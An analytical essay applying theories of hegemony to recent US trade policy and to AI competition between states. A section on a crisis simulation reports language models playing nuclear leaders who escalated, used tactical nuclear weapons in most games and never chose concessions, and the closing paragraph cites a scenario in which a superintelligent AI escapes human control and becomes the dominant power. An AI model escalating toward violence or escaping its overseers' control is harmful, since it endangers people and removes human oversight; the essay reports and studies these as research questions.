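A hegemon can stop supporting the rules without declining. *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers* (Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a hegemon needs: the capacity to make rules, the will to enforce them and followers who consent. A hegemon weakens when it loses capacity, and defects when it keeps its capacity but breaks the rules or stops upholding them. Both failures appear in Kindleberger's account of the Depression, in which Britain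 had weakened and the United States was unwilling to support the rules.

| | Weakening | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The state's share of output, trade or military strength | Its policy |
| Examples | The United States from the 1950s to the early 1970s | The United States in August 1971 and since 2025 |
| What other states must do | Share the costs that it no longer pays | Retaliate, or carry on without it |
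| How quickly it can be reversed | Over decades, if at all | At the next election |

Keohane's argument about maintaining regimes is mainly about a hegemon that weakens and becomes less able to support them. When he wrote, he could treat weakening and defection together, because he thought the United States was becoming both less able and less willing. In 2025 and 2026, the United States mostly defected. Its share of world output was about the same as in the early 1970s, but its average tariff rose several times over in a few months. Nye, Keohane's long-time co-author, thought American domestic politics was as important a cause of the erosion as China's rise. Nye (2025) also thought it might take until 2029 to know whether this was a lasting decline or another temporary disruption.

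The repeated game helps to explain why defection was so easy. Cooperation depends on the victims' willingness to punish a defector, and the Stimson Center noted that hardly any country except China and Canada retaliated against the tariffs. Many signed unequal deals instead, and Malaysia and Cambodia even accepted clauses about their economic relations with other countries. If nobody retaliates, a defector gets 5 in every round instead of 3, so defection is the better choice however patient the player is.

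American power probably explains this restraint. Keohane and Nye (2025) argued in *The End of the Long American Century* that a country with a trade deficit has the advantage in a tariff dispute because it has more imports to tax. China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, Japan 1.8 times and the European Union 1.6 times. The ratio is only 1.2 for Canada, but Canada's economy depends heavily on the American market. China was able to retaliate by other means, such as withholding rare minerals and pressuring American companies that operate there. Most countries have no such options, and many also rely on the United States for defence.

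This defends Keohane's theory, since the condition for cooperation was not met, but it also limits the theory's scope. Regimes can hold a powerful state to its word only if other states can punish it without too much harm to themselves. That is more likely once the powerful state has weakened, so a hegemon in decline may be easier to bind than one at its height. This agrees with *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, in which leaders keep the rules only if they expect to lose the lead one day.

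Defection can also weaken a dominant state. Keohane and Nye accepted that threats bring quick concessions, but they expected partners that no longer trust the United States to gradually reduce their dependence on it. They also pointed out that countries which retaliate against American tariffs can keep trading freely with one another. If partners do both, Washington will lose leverage while much of the trading system continues without the United States. It is too early to tell whether they will, because companies take years to move factories and find new customers.

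Hegemonic stability theory does not explain these events well either. Under both versions of the theory, the largest economy should favour open trade, but the United States closed its market while its economy was still the largest at market exchange rates. It also raised tariffs on allies that posed no threat to its position, which is hard to explain as a reaction to the rise of China. The episode fits Conybeare's argument about optimal tariffs better, because other countries hardly retaliated, whereas Lake had expected retaliation to restrain a hegemon.

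## What the theories can say about AI dominance

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and world power often depend on a claim about hegemons or rising states. Some writers infer that a race for AI could lead to war. Others infer that the winner could dominate permanently, or that the country that leads in AI will lead the world. These conclusions rely on different parts of the theories, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

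### Rising states and preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what governments would do if one of them came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that each state must protect itself because there is no world government. It adds that "some states may rise in their power and provoke alarm in their rivals", which it calls the Thucydides Trap, and concludes that states try to preserve their relative power.

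In their account, AI could give a state two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by using AI to locate all its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers or to build a missile defence that nothing could get through.

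A government that saw a rival approaching such a monopoly might attack the rival's data centres first. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this threat could keep the peace, because no state would dare to seek a monopoly if others could sabotage the attempt. They called the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommended building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

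Supporting the argument requires evidence that fear of a rival's rise makes states attack early. The strategy never uses Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries, so the argument does not depend on it. Houweling and Siccama's finding that overtaking doubled the rate of war is better evidence, but their table does not show which state attacked or why.

Organski's theory partly contradicts the argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues, because he held that war is least likely when the dominant state is far ahead. If the United States used AI to pull further ahead of China, his theory would predict less danger of war, while Hendrycks and colleagues would predict more. Part of the disagreement is about timing. A very large gap might be safe once it exists, but the months before it opens could be dangerous because the weaker state can still prevent it.

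The strategy gives two historical examples of preventive thinking, and neither attack took place. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The second example shows that governments take the idea seriously, although in this case the government decided against it. Researchers who study preventive conflict over AI disagree widely about how likely it is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, placed Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

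War could also come from uncertainty, even if no state overtakes another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both believe they would win. Moul had given the same reason for thinking that equality between great powers might be dangerous.

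### Decisive strategic advantage

Patell and Guest used a demanding definition of a decisive strategic advantage, under which the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstructed the argument that AI could provide one:

1. AI systems take over AI research. Progress speeds up, and the leader's head start grows.
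2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match.
3. It forces its rivals to stop their own AI programmes, by threat or by attack, which makes its lead permanent.

Amadori and colleagues quoted several versions of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

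The first step requires progress to accelerate. Suppose AI in two countries follows the same path, with one country six months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

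| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The leader's advantage more than triples in under a year, but the follower is still only six months behind. The acceleration has to end, because at this pace there would be infinitely many doublings before month 24. Once a shortage of chips, energy or ideas stopped the leader, the follower would reach the same level six months later. It could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's methods. Rendall and colleagues cited analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The argument for permanent dominance therefore depends heavily on the leader using a brief opportunity to stop its rivals.

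Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage through AI. A state that attacks a nuclear power has to be confident that it can tolerate the retaliation, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cited, argued that rivals could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest thought it was "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage was possible.

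Theories of hegemony offer almost no evidence on these steps, because no hegemon on any scholar's list had such an advantage. Britain could not stop its neighbours from raising tariffs in the late 1870s, when its power was near its height. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a closer precedent, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But the United States had few bombs in those years, and an AI monopoly might be easier to use.

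Hendrycks and colleagues compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison exaggerates what technology alone achieved, since Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox had struck the Aztec capital before it fell.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relied more directly on the idea of hegemony. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he wrote that democracies might turn their lead in AI "into a durable advantage" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". This requires a hegemon, or a coalition of democracies, whose lead does not erode. The American lead of 1991 eroded, and within two decades China had become a serious challenger. Amodei expects a different outcome because AI could improve itself. No earlier source of power could do this, so past cases cannot be used to test his claim.

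A decisive advantage would also undermine cooperation. Its holder could break agreements without fear of punishment and would not need rules to protect it in case it lost the lead.

Patell and Guest examined whether the United States could nevertheless promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and identified two difficulties:

- *The power shift.* A penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a state that AI had made far richer and stronger.
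- *The type shift.* Leaders change, and so do their aims. Even a sincere promise might not bind a later government, or the same government once dominance was within reach.

They thought the most reliable promises were those that made an attack difficult or impossible, whatever a later government wanted. They also noted that rivals might need only partial reassurance, because rivals may doubt that the United States will gain such an advantage or would want to use it against them.

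### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Political leaders and scholars both claim that the leader in AI will lead the world. Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A study of AI in China, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), drew on earlier work to argue that "just as past industrial revolutions transferred power to the more industrialized nations", AI could change the ranking of states again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quoted Drezner's summary of the usual scholarly view, that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

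These claims involve different mechanisms. The "more industrialized nations" were those that used machines most widely, while a near-monopoly on innovation concerns who developed the machines. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguished between the two in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He told ECIPE (2025), a trade policy think tank, that he began studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found evidence "very different from the standard story".

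Ding concluded that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy mattered more than leading in its invention. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and works well in combination with other advances. Electricity is an example. Countries gain most from it, in his account, when they train large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each industry. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews with a reply by Ding, discussed his three historical cases:

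| Period | Strongest in the new industries | Economic leader afterwards | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Britain | Mechanics' institutes and trade associations helped machinery to spread across industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing |
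| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers spread faster and more widely in the American economy |

Britain fits both explanations, so Ding's challenge to the leading-industry mechanism relies mainly on Germany and Japan. If he is right, Modelski, Thompson and Rasler put too much weight on which country dominates new industries, though they could still be right that economic growth pays for navies.

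Japan is the most interesting case because the two explanations give opposite predictions. But David Kang, one of the reviewers, thought Japan had been too small to overtake the United States. He put Japan's population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the output per head to match America's total output. Ding corrected the population figure to about half, which would still have required twice the American output per head. He replied that he measured power by both size and productivity. In the early 1990s Japan's output per head was about 85 per cent of America's, and its total output was 71 per cent.

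Kang's objection is a good one, because a small population could explain why Japan never overtook the United States even if computers had spread there just as quickly. Long-cycle theorists can also point out that a leading economy was only one of Modelski's four conditions for world leadership, and that Japan had no forces with global reach. Ding's finding is therefore strong evidence against the idea that dominating a new industry is enough for world leadership, but weaker evidence against long-cycle theory as a whole.

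Drezner accepted Ding's account of the past but doubted that anyone could use it to forecast. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and one may take decades to raise productivity. The ranking of states could therefore start to change long before anyone notices. Ding answered that researchers can identify likely candidates early by counting how many different fields have patents that use vocabulary related to a technology.

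American companies develop the strongest AI models, but Ding's theory favours the United States mainly because it has more software engineers spread across its economy and its businesses adopt new software more readily. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarised his position as "less about innovation than implementation". Ding thought American officials worried too much about secrets leaking to China, and warned that turning away Chinese students would shrink the supply of AI engineers.

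Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other reviewers, asked whether AI might be a special case because it can replace workers and so help spread itself. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who install them, a large trained workforce would matter much less. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argued that AI turns "capital into labor", so a nation's power could come to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI is. Ding's past cases cannot show which view is correct, because no earlier technology could do an engineer's job.

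### A base rate for the next leader

People can also use history to argue against lasting dominance. Every past hegemon lost its position, so an AI-powered hegemon presumably would too. This argument treats past leading states as a reference class, a set of cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case.

Laplace's rule is a simple way to make such an estimate from a few cases:

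probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we consider every possible rate equally likely. With no cases it gives a probability of 1/2, and it never gives a probability of 0 or 1.

If Britain counts once, there are three past leaders: Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain. Another state replaced each of them, so the chance that another state will replace the next leader is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 4/5. If Britain counts twice, as in Modelski's scheme, there are four past terms. Britain's first term was followed by its second, and another state took over after each of the other three, so the chance is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3.

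Even if the rule's assumptions hold, these estimates are uncertain. With three replacements in three cases, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the underlying rate is below one half. With three replacements in four cases, the chance is almost 1 in 5.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. A list of past leaders excludes, by definition, any state that still leads, so the calculation omits the United States, which has led since 1945 by Modelski's dates.

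Counting years instead of leaders fixes this. The leader was replaced three times in the 509 years between the end of the first global war in 1517 and 2026, or about once every 170 years. If the rate were constant, the chance of a replacement in any 20-year period would be about 11 per cent. The rate is probably not constant, and China's rise may have increased it. But the calculation shows that even if all hegemons eventually fall, the current one could easily last through the next two decades, the period that most concerns people who worry about AI.

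AI might also make the old cases irrelevant. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. If AI lets a leader entrench itself, the chance that another state replaces it might be only 5 per cent. If AI spreads so quickly that rivals catch up more easily than before, the chance of replacement might be 95 per cent. These three figures are only illustrations. The old cases give an 80 per cent chance of replacement if Britain is counted once. If we assume that AI would make those cases irrelevant only by entrenching the leader, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 5 = 42.5 per cent.

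| Assumption about AI | Chance of replacement, Britain counted once | Britain counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| The old pattern continues | 80% | 67% |
| 50% chance of a break, which would entrench the leader | 43% | 36% |
| 50% chance of a break, equally likely to go either way | 65% | 58% |
| 50% chance of a break, which would help rivals catch up | 88% | 81% |

If AI could break the historical pattern, counting Britain twice lowers the estimate by about 7 percentage points, while the assumed direction of the break changes it by 45. The result therefore depends mostly on an assumption about AI for which Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain provide no evidence. Very fast diffusion could also leave the world without a leading state, which a list of successive leaders does not allow for.

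### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations are an attractive source of new cases because there are so few historical ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer versions have since replaced them. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

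On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Two of the seven scenarios tested power transition theory by having a rising state confront a declining one. Payne reported that the models behaved largely as the theory predicts. States pressing for an advantage escalated faster in these scenarios. In every power transition game, the models' written reasoning mentioned closing windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. In one game, Claude wrote, "As the declining hegemon, I cannot afford to appear weak".

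This is weak evidence about how states behave, because the models had already encountered the theory. Their training data included much writing on strategy, as Payne acknowledged. The game's instructions also called one state the "rising challenger" and the other the "declining hegemon", and told the hegemon that appearing weak would accelerate its decline. Claude's remark closely follows those instructions.

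Payne defended the design. He thought it useful to give the models a recognisable setting. Each model also played both states in different games, and its style remained much the same. He argued that the models behaved too differently from one another for historical cues to have determined the results.

Switching sides shows that the models were not simply acting out the parts of Washington and Moscow, but it does not remove the effect of the words "declining hegemon", which appeared in the instructions whichever model played that part. The differences between models also count against power transition theory as much as they support Payne's design. In the power transition scenarios, GPT-5.2 faced the same shift in power as its more aggressive opponents, but it was mostly restrained and lost all three of its games against other models.

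The models were also aggressive in general. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of all games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Fast escalation in the power transition games may therefore have had little to do with rising and declining power. There were also very few of these games to compare, since they were only some of the nine games without a deadline.

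A better test would leave out the role labels and give the models only figures for each state's strength, with the gap closing in some games and staying constant in others. If the models still escalated more when the gap was closing, the wording of the roles could not explain the difference. That result would be evidence only about language models and the texts they learned from. It could matter in practice, because governments are exploring such models as advisers, and a model that has absorbed power transition theory might recommend early action to a government that fears decline.

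### Competition and agreements in 2026

In December 2026 the best public models are American, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. That lead is too small to show that American dominance is assured, but by the decisive-advantage argument it could be enough to secure dominance if progress accelerated sharply.

The United States is trying to widen the gap by restricting access to computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the Chinese company Moonshot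 expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost this access entirely.

The rule fits the security version of hegemonic stability theory, in which a state may give up trade that would enrich a dangerous rival. It should also provide evidence on Ding's argument. If Chinese businesses keep adopting AI quickly while Chinese laboratories fall further behind, the effect on productivity will help show whether invention or diffusion matters more. Productivity responds slowly, so a clear answer could take many years.

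Britain has proposed an agreement that could test whether cooperation on AI needs American leadership. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Under Keohane's theory, states can found such a regime without a hegemon, as oil importers did in 1974. But the theory also suggests that cooperation will be harder if states cannot quickly detect cheating, and AI is difficult to monitor. Independent checks would therefore be the most important part of the compact. Signing it would show little about a government's commitment, since almost any government can endorse human control in principle. Disclosing an embarrassing incident, or delaying a model because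 an outside inspector found a fault, would be better evidence.

The compact's membership matters too. In Snidal's loan fund, a few states could supply the good while others stayed out, but a few cautious states cannot make AI safe if a country outside the agreement builds a dangerous system. The strongest models are concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement that binds neither would provide little evidence about cooperation on the most advanced AI, however many other countries joined.

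### Reasons to use the theories and reasons to set them aside

The best reason to keep using the theories is that they describe mechanisms analysts can look for today. Power transition theorists ask whether a state is catching up and whether it is dissatisfied. Keohane asked whether governments can see and punish cheating. Ding also asks how quickly businesses adopt a technology. Analysts can investigate all of these questions for AI without knowing whether world leadership changes once a century.

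Other precedents are also few. The invention of nuclear weapons is a single case, and Ding counts only three industrial revolutions. Someone who rejects past hegemons as evidence because the sample is too small will usually rely on an even smaller sample, or on intuition.

One argument for setting the theories aside is that AI might shift power too quickly for them to apply. They are based on periods when fleets took decades to build and the ranking of economies changed over generations. If AI compressed such changes into months, governments would have no time for the slow adjustments the theories describe, such as new alliances, rearmament and trade negotiations. The sources of power might also change, if chips came to matter more than the size of a country's workforce.

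The theories can also support opposite policies. A government that believes leading industries make hegemons has a reason to race for AI, while one that fears rising powers provoke war has a reason to slow down. Governments can therefore pick whichever theory suits the policy they already prefer. Rendall and colleagues warned that a race would itself make war more likely and encourage laboratories to neglect safety.

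The last and most fundamental objection from Rendall and his co-authors is that all the theories assume the strongest actor in world politics will be a state, and that a state controls its own weapons. They argued that humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI, which might then become the dominant power itself. It would then matter little which country had built the AI, and no theory about the rise and fall of states would predict what came next.
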